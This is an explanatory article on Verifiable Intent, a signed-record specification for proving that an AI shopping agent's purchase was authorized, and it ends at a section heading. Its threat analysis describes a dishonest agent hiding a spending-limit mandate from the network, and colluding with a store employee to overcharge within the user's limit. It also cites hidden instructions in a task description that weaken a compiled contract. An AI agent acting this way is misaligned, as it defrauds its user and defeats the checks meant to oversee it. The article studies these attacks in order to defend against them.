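# Verifiable Intent: Mastercard and Google's proof that an AI agent's purchase was authorized

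## Why a purchase by an AI agent needs a new kind of proof

Verifiable Intent (VI) is an open specification for signed records that tie an AI agent's purchase to the approval of the person paying for it. Mastercard developed it with Google and published it on 5 March 2026. It covers shopping agents, which are AI systems that find products, assemble an order and start the payment for a user. A user might ask an agent to reorder groceries or book a trip within a budget, then do something else while it buys. With VI, the user signs the instruction beforehand, in a form that a merchant's or bank's computer can compare with the order.

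Online card payments have worked for decades without this kind of record because a person was at the checkout, and the other parties to the payment could infer from the person's behavior that he or she intended the purchase.

### An ordinary card payment

Suppose a shopper buys a $59 tennis racket from an online store. Five parties besides the shopper take part in the payment. The merchant is the store. The processor carries the payment data from the store's checkout into the banking system. The acquirer is the bank or payment company that accepts card payments for the merchant, and is often also the processor. The network, here Mastercard, connects acquirers with the banks that issue cards. The issuer is the shopper's bank.

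Mastercard's *Chargebacks Made Simple Guide* (2023) describes how a card purchase is processed. During authorization, the shopper gives the card details to the merchant, and the acquirer asks Mastercard which bank issued the card. Mastercard's system validates the card's security features and forwards the purchase information to the issuer. If the issuer approves, the approval travels back through Mastercard and the acquirer to the merchant, and the shopper gets a receipt. In the next stage, clearing, the acquirer sends the purchase information through Mastercard again so that the issuer can put the charge on the shopper's statement, usually within a day.

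None of these parties has a statement from the shopper of what the shopper wanted. The merchant comes closest, since someone put a racket in the cart on its site, typed in an address and clicked "buy". The processor and the acquirer have a well-formed request from a merchant they already serve, and they rely on the merchant for the rest. Mastercard knows that the card details are valid. The issuer can check that the account is open and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. It may also use 3-D Secure, which EMVCo, the technical body behind the common card specifications, describes as a way to authenticate consumers in online payments. That check gives the issuer good evidence about who is paying, but the cart's contents normally stay with the merchant.

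In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2026), calls tapping a card or clicking "buy" a simple, visible sign of intent that every party understood. The sign is fairly weak because a thief can also click "buy", so the card system has a procedure for cases where the cardholder did not intend the purchase.

That procedure is the chargeback. A cardholder who objects to a charge complains to the issuer, and only the issuer can start the process. Mastercard then credits the issuer and debits the acquirer, which ordinarily passes the loss on to the merchant. The acquirer can accept this or send the transaction back with documents showing why the charge was good, in which case the money moves back to it. If the issuer still disagrees, it can escalate to arbitration, where Mastercard decides who pays. Mastercard sorts the permitted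 reasons into four groups:

- fraud, including the claim that the cardholder never authorized the payment
- faults in the authorization step
- errors at the point of sale, such as a double charge or a wrong amount
- disputes over the goods themselves, for instance when they never arrived or did not match their description

Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a study sponsored by Mastercard and produced by the research firm Javelin, estimates that merchants had $34 billion in card transactions charged back to them in 2025. Merchants reported paying third parties an average of $46 per chargeback, on top of $82 in internal costs, so handling a dispute over our $59 racket would cost the store more than twice the racket's price. In three-quarters of disputes, the cardholder went to the issuer without contacting the merchant.

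Some of those cardholders did make the purchase. The industry calls it friendly fraud when a buyer disputes a legitimate charge because they don't recognize it or don't want to pay. Escalent finds it especially troublesome online, where a merchant can rarely establish who placed the order and a customer can say a child did.

### When an agent presses "buy"

A shopper might tell an agent on Monday to buy a racket for under $100, and on Thursday the agent finds one and pays with the shopper's card. The payment can pass through the same stages as one the shopper makes in person at the checkout page, with valid card details and an account in good standing. But software made the click on Thursday, so no one can infer from the click alone that the shopper approved that purchase.

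The merchant can't tell whether the shopper wanted this racket, or whether the agent had permission to spend anything. If a chargeback comes, the acquirer has no human order to document. The issuer has to tell a legitimate agent from a thief's program when neither behaves like the cardholder at a keyboard. The issuer may not even know that an agent took part. In September 2026, EMVCo's draft framework for agent payments listed a common marker for such transactions as something EMVCo may consider for future publications (EMVCo, 2026).

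Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the overview that accompanies the specification, lists a risk for each of five parties. One party is the credential provider, the bank or wallet that supplies and vouches for the user's payment credential. The table shows each party's risk beside the evidence it has when a person makes the purchase.

| Party | Evidence when a person clicks "buy" | Risk when an agent buys, according to Mastercard |
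|---|---|---|
| User | Their own memory of the order | The agent overspends, picks the wrong product or deals with an untrusted merchant |
| Merchant | The click at its own checkout | More chargebacks, and no proof that the agent had authority |
| Payment network | A request with valid card details | Unclear liability in a dispute, because it is unclear who authorized the payment |
| Credential provider | Its own checks on the cardholder | An agent uses the credential beyond what the user allowed |
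| Agent platform | None, since it has no part in the purchase | Liability for the agent's actions without a provable chain of authorization |

Mastercard's list omits the acquirer, which is a little odd because a chargeback debits the acquirer first. Mastercard also gives no figures for these risks, and it is the company offering the remedy. But the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association best known for its work on replacing passwords, also says that service providers have no reliable, interoperable way to verify who authorized an action, under what conditions and with what limits. Its board includes Mastercard's competitors Visa and American Express, so the diagnosis has support beyond Mastercard.

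The older checks are worst at enforcing the limits a consumer sets for an agent. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first $70 purchase complies, and the next two may as well, but a fourth could exceed the monthly limit even though the card is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. Stricter cardholder authentication would not catch this, since nobody has stolen anything. Someone involved in the payment has to know the limit, but merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

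Agents also make disputes harder to judge. When a cardholder complains about the racket, the agent may have ignored the instruction, the cardholder may have forgotten what they asked for on Monday, or they may regret the purchase and blame the agent. The payment data look the same in each case. Consumers also seem wary. In research that PYMNTS reports, 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payments.

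If a purchase is disputed, the agent's operator could produce a log of the conversation in which the shopper gave the instruction. But the operator controls that log and may be liable for the agent's mistake, so a bank on the other side of the dispute would have to trust that the log was complete and unedited. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues for VI partly because it lets issuers, networks and merchants each validate the user's authorization without relying on such proprietary logs. To do that, they need a record that its keeper cannot change without being detected, and cryptography has had a standard way of making one for decades.

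### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short number calculated from a longer piece of data by a fixed rule. The same data always give the same hash, and a good rule makes it infeasible to find different data with the same hash. Comparing a document's current hash with its original one is therefore a quick way to check whether someone has altered the document.

A key pair consists of two mathematically related numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. To create a digital signature, the owner combines the private key with the hash of a document. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, but only someone with the private key can produce a matching signature.

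The racket order can illustrate this with arithmetic. If the racket is product 41 in the store's catalog, the quantity is 1 and the price is $59, the order can be written as the single number 41159. A toy hash that divides this number by 33 and keeps the remainder gives 8.

The shopper's private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the shopper's device raises the hash to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

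8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves a remainder of 2.

The signature is 2, and the device sends it along with the order. The store never learns the number 7. It uses the public key to raise the signature to the third power and gets 2³ = 8. It also hashes the order it received and gets 8. The results match, so the store accepts the signature.

Suppose someone along the way changes the price to $89. The order is now 41189, and its hash is 5. The signature still yields 8, so the check fails, and the store can tell that the shopper's device didn't sign this order.

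This example uses RSA, one of several common signature methods, with numbers small enough to work out on paper. Numbers this small provide no security, because a forger could try all 33 possible signatures, or factor 33 into 3 times 11 and work out the private key. Many different orders also have the same remainder, so a signature on one would be valid for the others. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and far better hash rules, but the check has the same form.

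A valid signature ties a document to a key, but the store in the example still has to learn that the public key belongs to the cardholder. VI handles this with a chain of signed records that starts at the credential provider. If the shopper is absent when the agent buys, they sign limits in advance instead of a finished order, so the merchant or network has to check both that the signature is valid and that the purchase falls within the limits. Mastercard says the specification uses existing formats and "no novel cryptography".

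### What Mastercard released in March 2026

On 5 March Mastercard published the specification on GitHub, along with an initial reference implementation, which is working sample code, in Python. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute both, including in commercial products. The specification is a draft, version 0.1, according to its overview document. Mastercard maintains it and accepts outside contributions.

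The draft covers the format of the signed records, the types of limit a user can set and the procedures for checking them. Mastercard puts several things out of scope, including user enrollment with credential providers, key management, compliance with payment regulation and dispute resolution. In the announcement, Fourez writes that all parties can rely on a clear audit trail to settle a dispute "quickly and fairly", but the specification supplies only evidence and has no rule for deciding who wins.

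Developers could read and test the design from the first day, but its use in live card payments depended on work that Mastercard had yet to deliver. Mastercard said it would build VI into the programming interfaces of Mastercard Agent Pay, its program for payments by registered AI agents, "in the coming months". Interface specifications and developer tools were to follow "soon". Its longer-term plans, which had no date, were a link to Verifiable Credentials (a web standard for digital proofs of identity and similar facts) and complementary standards for conversational AI in commerce.

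Press reports differ on how many companies backed the launch. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* names six, including Google, but omits Adyen and Worldpay. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) counts eight besides Google but names only seven. Mastercard's page carries statements from eight companies: Google, Adyen, Basis Theory, Checkout.com, Getnet, Fiserv, IBM and Worldpay (now Global Payments, according to the Indian edition of Fourez's announcement). Google helped develop VI, so seven of the eight are outside endorsers.

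Five of the seven companies that gave statements handle card payments for merchants. The other two are IBM and Basis Theory, which protects stored card data. No card-issuing bank or retailer gave a statement, though issuers and merchants are the ones who would have to rely on the records. PYMNTS called the support "commitments", which overstates most of it. Fiserv spoke of integrating with Agent Pay, and IBM spoke of aligning VI with its own software for coordinating agents. Adyen said only that approaches like this one can help merchants.

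Mastercard's Fourez calls VI "aligned with" two open Google protocols, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for authorizing payments by agents, and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), for building and completing orders. Fourez also calls VI "designed to be protocol agnostic", meaning that it should also work with other protocols. The foundations Fourez names are not AP2 and UCP but specifications from the FIDO Alliance, EMVCo and two bodies that set internet and web standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* describes VI as "AP2-compatible", and Kaushik writes that VI fits naturally with AP2 without depending on it.

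Google also contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and Mastercard separately contributed VI. The alliance announced both contributions on 28 April 2026. Its payments working group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, took on developing both into shared specifications.

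## The chain of signed records

Mastercard's documentation gives a sample instruction for an agent that shops on its own: "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse." Three parties sign records for this purchase. The credential provider, such as the user's bank, signs one when the user enrolls a phone. The user signs a second record that states the limits on the purchase. Once the agent has found a racket and some balls, it signs two more, one for the store and one for the payment network.

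Mastercard calls these layers 1, 2 and 3, or L1, L2 and L3. L1 contains the public key of the user's phone, which a merchant needs to check the signature on L2. L2 contains the agent's public key, which the merchant needs to check the signature on L3. A merchant that trusts the provider can therefore follow the keys from provider to user to agent, even if it has never dealt with that user or agent.

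The tennis purchase uses autonomous mode, in which the user signs limits in advance and the agent completes the purchase alone. VI also has an immediate mode, in which the user reviews and signs the final order. The lifetimes in the table come from the version 0.1 draft, which marks most as approximate.

| Record | Signer | Main contents | Key for checking the next record | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
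| L1 | Credential provider | Email address, last four digits of the card number, card network | User's device key | About a year |
| L2, autonomous mode | User's device | Limits on the order and the payment | Agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| L2, immediate mode | User's device | Final order and payment | None | About 15 minutes |
| L3a | Agent | Final payment, for the network | None | About 5 minutes |
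| L3b | Agent | Final order, for the merchant | None | About 5 minutes |

### Signed records with hideable fields

These records all use the SD-JWT (Selective Disclosure JSON Web Token) format. JSON is a common way of writing data as names and values, such as the name "email" and the value "ana@example.com". A JSON Web Token is JSON with a digital signature. The signature on an ordinary token covers the whole text, so if Ana deleted her email address before showing the token to a store, the signature would no longer match.

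Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, define a way around this. The issuer signs hashes of the hideable fields and hands over the fields separately. For Ana's email address, it works like this:

1. The issuer generates a long random number, called a salt.
2. It writes the salt, the field's name and the field's value as a list of three items. The standard calls this list a disclosure.
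3. It hashes the disclosure to get a digest.
4. It puts the digest in the token under the name "_sd", leaves the email address out, and signs the token.
5. It gives Ana the signed token and all the disclosures.

If Ana wants a store to see her address, her phone sends the disclosure containing it along with the token. The store hashes the disclosure and looks for the result among the digests in the token. If it finds a match, it knows the issuer vouched for this address. If Ana's phone leaves the disclosure out, the store has only a digest it can't interpret, but the issuer's signature is still valid.

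The salt is necessary because many fields are easy to guess. The last four digits of a card number have only 10,000 possible values, so a store that received an unsalted hash could try them all in a fraction of a second. With a random salt of 128 bits, the usual length, the store would also have to guess the salt, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Ana's L1 has the same signature, digests and public key each time she presents it, whichever fields she hides. If two stores compare what they received, they can tell that they served the same customer, even if neither saw her email address. To prevent this, she would need a fresh L1 with a fresh key for each store.

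### Key binding and delegation

Someone who intercepts the token and its disclosures could copy them and pretend to be Ana. To prevent this, the issuer puts the public key of Ana's phone in the token, in a field called "cnf", short for confirmation. A verifier (anyone who checks the records, usually the merchant or the network) can then require the holder to prove possession of the matching private key, according to *SD-JWT VC* (2026). This is a draft for digital credentials from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for these formats.

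Ana's phone supplies the proof by signing a short additional token. According to *Credential Presentation (SD-JWT)*, documentation from the identity verification company Proof, that token contains the time, the intended recipient and a nonce (a number meant to be used once). Its "sd_hash" field contains a hash of the issuer's token together with the disclosures that Ana's phone is sending. If a thief adds or removes a disclosure in transit, the hash no longer matches.

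This is enough when Ana presents her own credential, but an agent needs more. The agent could forward everything it got from Ana, but so could a thief who had copied it. The IETF's *Delegate SD-JWT* (2026), a draft that lists purchases by AI agents as one use for delegation, points out that someone who merely forwards such a presentation can't prove that they were its original recipient. They also can't hide parts of the transaction data before passing it on.

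In VI, Ana's signature therefore covers more than the usual proof of possession, because L2 is a key-binding token for L1 that also contains mandates, which are signed statements of what the agent may buy or pay. The mandates have their own "cnf" field containing the agent's public key, so only a program with the agent's private key can sign a matching L3.

VI requires a signature method called ES256, as Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Trust*, a proposal for insuring users against agents' mistakes. ES256 uses elliptic curves, so its arithmetic differs from that in the RSA example with the $59 racket, but the two keys have the same roles.

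### The provider's credential

L1 ties Ana's phone to her card account. It contains nothing about any purchase, so she can use the same L1 for everything she buys in a year. It includes only the last four digits of her card number, so a store that saw every field still couldn't charge the card.

The rest of the chain depends on the provider enrolling the right phone. If a bank enrolls a thief's phone under Ana's account, the thief can sign mandates that pass every check, because L1 contains the thief's key. VI doesn't cover enrollment, so a merchant that accepts an L1 also accepts the provider's way of identifying its customers. Enrollment is familiar work for a bank that already runs a mobile app, and banks already enroll phones for mobile wallets in much the same way.

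### The user's mandate

On Monday, Ana tells the agent what she wants, and her phone signs an L2 containing two mandates. The checkout mandate is for a racket and some balls from Tennis Warehouse. The payment mandate allows a payment of less than $300 to Tennis Warehouse. Both are open mandates, which set limits for a future purchase. Software can check the amount, merchant and payee, but the draft treats descriptive details such as brand and color as information only.

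Both mandates contain the agent's public key, and the draft requires the two copies to be identical. Without this rule, one program could build the order while another, possibly unknown to Ana, paid for it. L2 also contains an "sd_hash" of L1, so nobody can move the mandates to a different card credential.

Ana's L2 can last up to 30 days, which suits an agent that waits for a price to drop. Mastercard also lists automated replenishment as a use for autonomous mode, but an agent that reorders groceries all year would need Ana to sign at least 13 L2s.

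Ana spoke a sentence, but what she signs is a set of fields that software produced from it, such as a maximum amount and a list of merchants. According to *Payment Mandate*, a document in Google's AP2, the shopping agent itself drafts the payment mandate. A trusted surface, which is a screen run by ordinary, non-AI code, then shows the draft to the user. The agent therefore writes the limits on its own spending, and Ana's review is the safeguard against a bad draft.

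*RAILS*, a proposal by de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) for judging whether an agent has met its obligations, faces the same difficulty. They describe a user who pastes in a task description with hidden instructions, which weaken the terms when software compiles the description into a contract. They recommend that the parties sign the compiled contract, since later checks will use it. VI already works this way, but as they concede about their own system, no protocol can help a user who doesn't read before signing.

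### Passkeys and fingerprints

Ana's phone keeps her private key in protected storage and uses it to sign only after she passes a fingerprint, face or PIN check. If she uses a fingerprint, it doesn't go into the record. The merchant receives the signature and can check it against the key in L1. The FIDO Alliance describes a biometric step that the consumer must complete before an agent can finish a purchase.

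In autonomous mode, that step happens when Ana signs L2. One fingerprint on Monday can cover a purchase made that Thursday or four weeks later. The fingerprint is evidence that Ana was there when her phone signed the limits, not that she would have liked the racket the agent chose.

A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password. A website stores the public key, and when the user logs in, it sends a random challenge for the user's device to sign. Passkeys have their own signature format, which covers the challenge and some data about the device's check of the user, so a passkey can't sign an L2 directly. A wallet could use the passkey to unlock a separate signing key, or put a hash of the mandate where the random challenge normally goes. VI's layout, in which a device key contained in L1 signs L2, fits the separate signing key better.

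With a passkey signature, the merchant can learn whether the device checked the user's fingerprint, face or PIN, because the signature covers a flag that records this. An ordinary ES256 signature on L2 has no such flag, so the merchant has to rely on the provider to enroll only keys that a device protects properly. Even then, a child who knows the PIN to Ana's phone can produce a valid signature.

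The proof also depends on what the screen shows the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* gives the example of someone buying a Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The data for approval contains a small table to display, with the rabbit's name, quantity and price, and the mandates in machine-readable form. The user reads the table, but the merchant and network rely on the mandates. If faulty or malicious code on the phone displayed a different table, the signature on the mandates would still be valid.

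### The agent's two records

Mastercard's example has no prices, so suppose that on Thursday the agent finds a racket for $249 and balls for $18, a total of $267. Tennis Warehouse's server writes up the order and signs it, which commits the store to that price. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines this signed order as a field called "checkout_jwt", and VI uses the same name. The agent can now commit to paying the $267.

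The agent signs L3a for the network and L3b for the merchant. L3a contains the amount, the payment instrument and a "transaction_id". L3b contains the store's signed order and a "checkout_hash". Both are closed mandates, which approve one specific purchase. They expire after about five minutes, so a stolen copy soon becomes useless.

The two records need a link because they go to different places. Without one, someone could steal a signed payment mandate and use it to pay for an unrelated order, an attack described in AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*. To prevent this, the agent hashes the store's signed order and puts the hash in both records, as "transaction_id" in L3a and "checkout_hash" in L3b. The two values must match.

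The toy hash from the $59 racket example shows this. Writing the two prices one after the other gives 24918, and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 3, which the agent puts in both L3a and L3b. A real hash covers the store's whole signed order, including the items.

### What the merchant and the network see

The merchant must check the order, and the network must check the payment. According to Hua and colleagues, each L3 record is bound to L2 with only the disclosures its recipient needs. L3a contains an "sd_hash" of L2 with the payment mandate disclosed, and L3b contains one with the checkout mandate disclosed. Each recipient can recalculate its hash without seeing the other mandate.

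| Information in the tennis purchase | Merchant | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys of Ana's phone and the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's limits on items and merchants | Yes | Digest only |
| Ana's $300 limit | Digest only | Yes |
| The order: racket and balls, with prices | Yes | No |
| The payment: $267 and the payment instrument | Its own total only | Yes |
| Hash of the store's signed order | Yes | Yes |

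The signed text can contain a single digest in place of an entire mandate, with the mandate's contents in a separate disclosure. AP2's sample open checkout mandate has this form.

The division is useful to Ana because a store that knew she would pay up to $300 might show her agent a $299 bundle. The network learns how much she spent at Tennis Warehouse but not what she bought. It can't work out the order by hashing likely combinations of rackets and balls, because the hash also covers the store's signature, which only the store can produce. But VI controls only what the records reveal. If the agent mentions the $300 budget to the store's chatbot while asking for recommendations, the store learns it even though the payment mandate is hidden.

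Selective disclosure also lets a dishonest agent try to hide a spending limit. The agent chooses which disclosures to send and calculates the "sd_hash" itself, so it could withhold the payment mandate with the $300 limit from the network and supply a hash that matches the remaining disclosures. The signatures and hashes would all be correct, but the network couldn't check the limit. The network therefore has to reject any chain that lacks the mandate meant for it.

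Neither party automatically has both L3 records, so neither can compare the two hashes without help. VI doesn't cover transport protocols, so whichever protocol carries the purchase has to bring the hash from the merchant's side to the network's side, or give both records to someone who can compare them. Checking the rule that both mandates in L2 must contain the same agent key also depends on the protocol in this way.

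### When the user is present

Mastercard's example for immediate mode is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". Ana sees the finished order on her phone, and her L2 contains the store's signed order and the final payment values. The mandates have no "cnf" field, so L2 doesn't authorize anyone else to sign. There is no L3, and the agent only forwards what Ana signed.

A compromised agent can do much less harm here. It could lose the L2 or hold it until it expires, about 15 minutes later. It could also have steered Ana toward an overpriced brand beforehand. But it can't change the price to $6.99 or send the money to another store, because either change would invalidate Ana's signature. In autonomous mode, the same agent could make any purchase her limits allowed.

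Immediate mode is less convenient for Ana because she has to be available when the order is ready, so it is no use for watching prices overnight. Mastercard suggests it for one-click purchases, reorders and other cases where the user confirms the order. Mastercard also presents the two modes as a way to adopt VI gradually. Immediate mode is easier to start with because a merchant that supports only this mode has two layers to check and no limits to interpret.

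### Checking the chain

For autonomous mode, Hua and colleagues list four things to verify: the signatures, the "sd_hash" links, the expiry dates, and whether the final values satisfy the limits that the verifier can see. In March 2026, Will Sarg added VI support to ZeroClaw, an open-source AI agent, working from the specification without copying Mastercard's code. His code has separate functions to check the dates, the "sd_hash" links, the match between the two L3 records, the hash of the order, and the limits. It passed its 44 tests, which suggests that the draft specification is clear enough for an outsider to build from, although the project's own developers wrote those tests.

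Several of the checks depend on a key or a value from an earlier one, which gives a natural order:

1. Check the provider's signature on L1, using a provider key that the verifier already trusts.
2. Check that none of the records has expired.
3. Check the signature on L2 with the phone's key from L1, and check that the "sd_hash" in L2 matches the L1 that came with it.
4. Hash every disclosure and find the result among the signed digests. Reject the chain if a mandate that the verifier needs is missing.
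5. Check the signature on L3 with the agent's key from the mandate, and check that the "sd_hash" in L3 matches L2 and its disclosures.
6. Hash the store's signed order and compare the result with the "checkout_hash" in L3b. Compare that in turn with the "transaction_id" in L3a.
7. Compare the final order and payment with the limits in L2.

In the fifth step, the verifier has to take the agent's key from the mandate. L3's header also contains a copy of the key, but anyone can put their own key in a header and sign with the matching private key. The copy is harmless if the verifier compares it with the key that Ana approved.

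In immediate mode, the verifier skips the fifth step, because there is no L3, and the seventh, because L2 has final values instead of limits. It still has to confirm that the payment mandate refers to the order Ana approved, but both mandates are now in the same L2.

### Changing one price

Suppose someone raises the price of the racket from $249 to $269 after the agent has signed. The new total, $287, is still under Ana's limit, so the seventh check would pass. An outsider who intercepted the order would still fail, because the store's signature would no longer match the text.

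A dishonest employee with access to the store's key could sign the new order. The prices now make 26918, and the toy hash is 23. L3b still has a "checkout_hash" of 3, so the sixth check fails. If the employee changes the 3 to 23, the agent's signature on L3b no longer matches, and the fifth check fails.

The employee now needs the agent's cooperation, or its private key. Suppose the agent signs a new L3b with the number 23. L3a still has a "transaction_id" of 3, so the sixth check fails again until the agent also signs a new L3a for $287. Every check then passes. Ana has overpaid by $20, but $287 is within the $300 she allowed the agent to spend.

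If the store and the agent raise the price of the racket to $289, the total comes to $307. They can sign matching records as before, but the seventh check fails because Ana's payment mandate has a limit of $300. If they change the limit to $350, the hash of the altered disclosure doesn't appear in L2, and adding it to L2 invalidates Ana's signature. They could sign L2 with a key of their own, but L1 contains the key of Ana's phone, and replacing that key invalidates the bank's signature. To get the $307 charge past the checks, they would need Ana's private key or the bank's.

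## The limits a user can sign

The last step in checking Ana's tennis purchase is to compare it with the limits in L2. Each limit is a constraint, a small block of data with a type (such as "payment.budget") and values (such as a maximum and a currency). The verifier has a rule for each type, and the purchase must satisfy every constraint in the mandate. If Ana wants a limit that no type covers, she can tell the agent, but no merchant or bank will check it.

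### Eight types in VI, ten in AP2

VI almost certainly defines eight constraint types, though one source gives five. Revka (2026), software that runs AI agents and follows Mastercard's constraint document, has eight, and Sarg also counts eight in *zeroclaw/src/verifiable_intent/mod.rs*. These counts may not be independent, because Revka's code has much the same structure as Sarg's, but Pico (2026), in *Mastercard Just Open-Sourced the L3 Authorization Layer*, also counts eight after going through the specification. The figure of five comes from Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the introduction to the published code, where one sample script has the label "All 5 constraint types". The script probably covers only some of the types or has an outdated label.

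Version 0.2 of AP2 has ten types of limit, seven of which have a counterpart in VI. The conditions in the table come from AP2, except for the subscription limit, which only VI has.

| Limit | The purchase passes if | VI | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | The store is on the list | Yes | Yes |
| Line items | The order has every required item and nothing else | Yes | Yes |
| Allowed payees | The recipient of the money is on the list | Yes | Yes |
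| Amount range | The currency matches and the amount is within the range | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | This payment plus all earlier ones is within the maximum | Yes | Yes |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last purchase, and the agent has purchases left | Yes | Yes |
| Reference | The order belongs to the checkout mandate that the user signed with this payment mandate | Yes | Yes |
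| Merchant recurrence | The merchant's charges follow the agreed schedule | Yes | No |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list | No | Yes |
| Allowed payment initiators | The company starting the bank transfer is on the list | No | Yes |
| Execution date | The payment date is within the window | No | Yes |

AP2's example list of payment instruments has a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. VI has less need for such a list because its open payment mandate names a single instrument. Merchant recurrence suits a subscription, where the merchant charges the card on a schedule. With agent recurrence, the agent places a new order each time.

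Even the shared types have different names. VI's "payment.amount" is "payment.amount_range" in AP2, and VI's "payment.allowed_payee" is "payment.allowed_payees". Verifiers match these names exactly, so a VI verifier needs a translation step before it can read AP2's limits.

### Lists, ranges and references

According to AP2, the merchant evaluates the checkout limits, while the credential provider and the network, if one is involved, evaluate the payment limits. All of them must use ordinary code, not a language model. Merchants and payees are listed separately because the network can't see the checkout mandate and needs its own list of who may receive the money. The lists can also differ, for instance when a marketplace collects payment for a small seller.

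The agent can hide each entry on a merchant list separately. If Ana approves five stores, Tennis Warehouse needs to see only its own entry. AP2 treats a list with no visible entries as invalid, so the agent can't avoid the limit by hiding all five.

If the list and the order both give an ID for the store, Revka's code compares only the IDs. In one of its tests, "Merchant A" matches an entry called "Different Name" because the IDs are the same. If either ID is missing, the name and website must both match character for character, so an extra slash at the end of a web address would cause a rejection.

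The amount range applies to the whole payment, including any shipping and tax the store adds. There is no currency conversion. The range includes its maximum, so Ana's "under $300" should become a maximum of 29,999 cents.

The execution date limit has an earliest and a latest date, and the user can leave out either one. In AP2, a closed payment mandate without a date means immediate payment. The evaluation rule doesn't mention that case, but a verifier presumably has to use the current time.

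The reference limit prevents an agent from using a checkout mandate with the wrong payment mandate. Suppose Ana has signed one pair of mandates for tennis gear under $300 and another for a laptop under $2,000. Without a reference, the agent might pair the tennis checkout mandate with the laptop's payment mandate and spend $1,900 on a racket. Each open payment mandate therefore contains a hash of the open checkout mandate that goes with it. In AP2's sample flow, the merchant sends this hash with the payment, and the merchant's processor compares it with the one Ana signed. The processor can do this without seeing the list of items.

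### One pair of sneakers

AP2's documentation includes sample mandates for a pair of sneakers. The user approves one pair of the SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold in women's size 9, from a store called Demo Merchant, for at most $200. Both open mandates expire after one hour. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task.

The agent signs a closed payment mandate for 19,900 cents 13 seconds after the user's approval, and a closed checkout mandate six seconds later. The purchase meets every limit. The amount is in range, the currency is US dollars on both sides, and Demo Merchant is on both lists. The order has exactly one item, with the approved product ID. The hash in the payment mandate's reference matches the one that ties the closed checkout mandate to the open one.

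Changing one detail at a time shows how narrow this permission is:

| Change to the $199 order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The price falls to $120 | Passes | The minimum is zero |
| The price rises to $200 | Passes | The maximum is allowed |
| The price rises to $200.01 | Fails | Over the maximum by one cent |
| The store adds $10 for shipping | Fails | The payment is now $209 |
| The price is €150 | Fails | Wrong currency |
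| Another store sells the same pair for $150 | Fails | The store is on neither list |
| The agent picks size 8.5 | Fails | Different product ID |
| The agent orders two pairs at $95 each | Fails | Wrong quantity, though the total is only $190 |
| The agent adds socks for $1 | Fails | Nothing in the mandate allows socks |
| The agent pays 61 minutes after the approval | Fails | The mandates have expired |

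The credential provider or the network has to stop a payment of $200.01, because Demo Merchant can't see the $200 maximum. Neither the provider nor the network can see the order, so they depend on Demo Merchant to reject the wrong size, even though it would profit from the sale.

The user would probably have welcomed the $150 offer from another store. To allow it, they would have had to list that store in advance, along with the store's product ID if that differed. A user who wants the agent to look for bargains therefore has to sign longer lists, and each addition gives the agent more ways to buy the wrong thing.

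### Shoes and socks

Matching an order to a list of items is harder when the user accepts alternatives. In AP2's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, either red or blue, and one pair of socks. The check should accept an order for red shoes and socks but reject one for red shoes and blue shoes.

A simple program could wrongly accept red shoes and blue shoes because they are two items, as the user requested, and both are on the list of acceptable products. The program also has to check that each product meets a different requirement.

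AP2 suggests treating this as a maximum-flow problem, a standard type of problem in computer science that asks how much can move through a network of pipes with limited capacity. The network for an order has these parts:

- A pipe runs from the source to each requirement, with a capacity equal to the quantity the user wants. Here the shoe pipe and the sock pipe each have a capacity of 1.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each requirement to every product in the order that would satisfy it.
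- A pipe runs from each product to the drain, with a capacity equal to the quantity in the order.

The order passes if the maximum flow equals both the number of items the user wants and the number in the order.

If the order contains socks and red shoes, one unit flows through the shoe requirement to the red shoes and another through the sock requirement to the socks. The flow is 2, which matches both the number of items the user wants and the number in the order, so the order passes. If the order contains red shoes and blue shoes, the shoe requirement connects to both products but can carry only one unit. The sock requirement connects to nothing because there are no socks. The flow is 1 instead of 2, so the order fails.

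| Order | Items wanted | Items in order | Maximum flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Blue shoes, socks | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Red shoes, blue shoes | 2 | 2 | 1 | Fails |
| Red shoes | 2 | 1 | 1 | Fails |
| Red shoes, blue shoes, socks | 2 | 3 | 2 | Fails |

For shoes and socks, a program could get the same results by counting the items for each requirement. The flow method becomes useful when requirements overlap. Suppose Ana wants a red or blue pair for herself and a red pair for her sister, and the agent orders one of each color. A program that goes down the list might assign the red pair to Ana, find no red pair left for her sister and reject a valid order. A maximum-flow algorithm would assign the blue pair to Ana and the red one to her sister, for a flow of 2.

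The rule requires exact quantities. Ana asked for "some balls", but her mandate has to state a number, and it can't include an optional item or "up to three cans". AP2 also doesn't let an agent split one open checkout mandate across several orders. If the racket is cheaper at one store and the balls at another, Ana has to sign separate mandates to buy from both.

### Limits that need a running total

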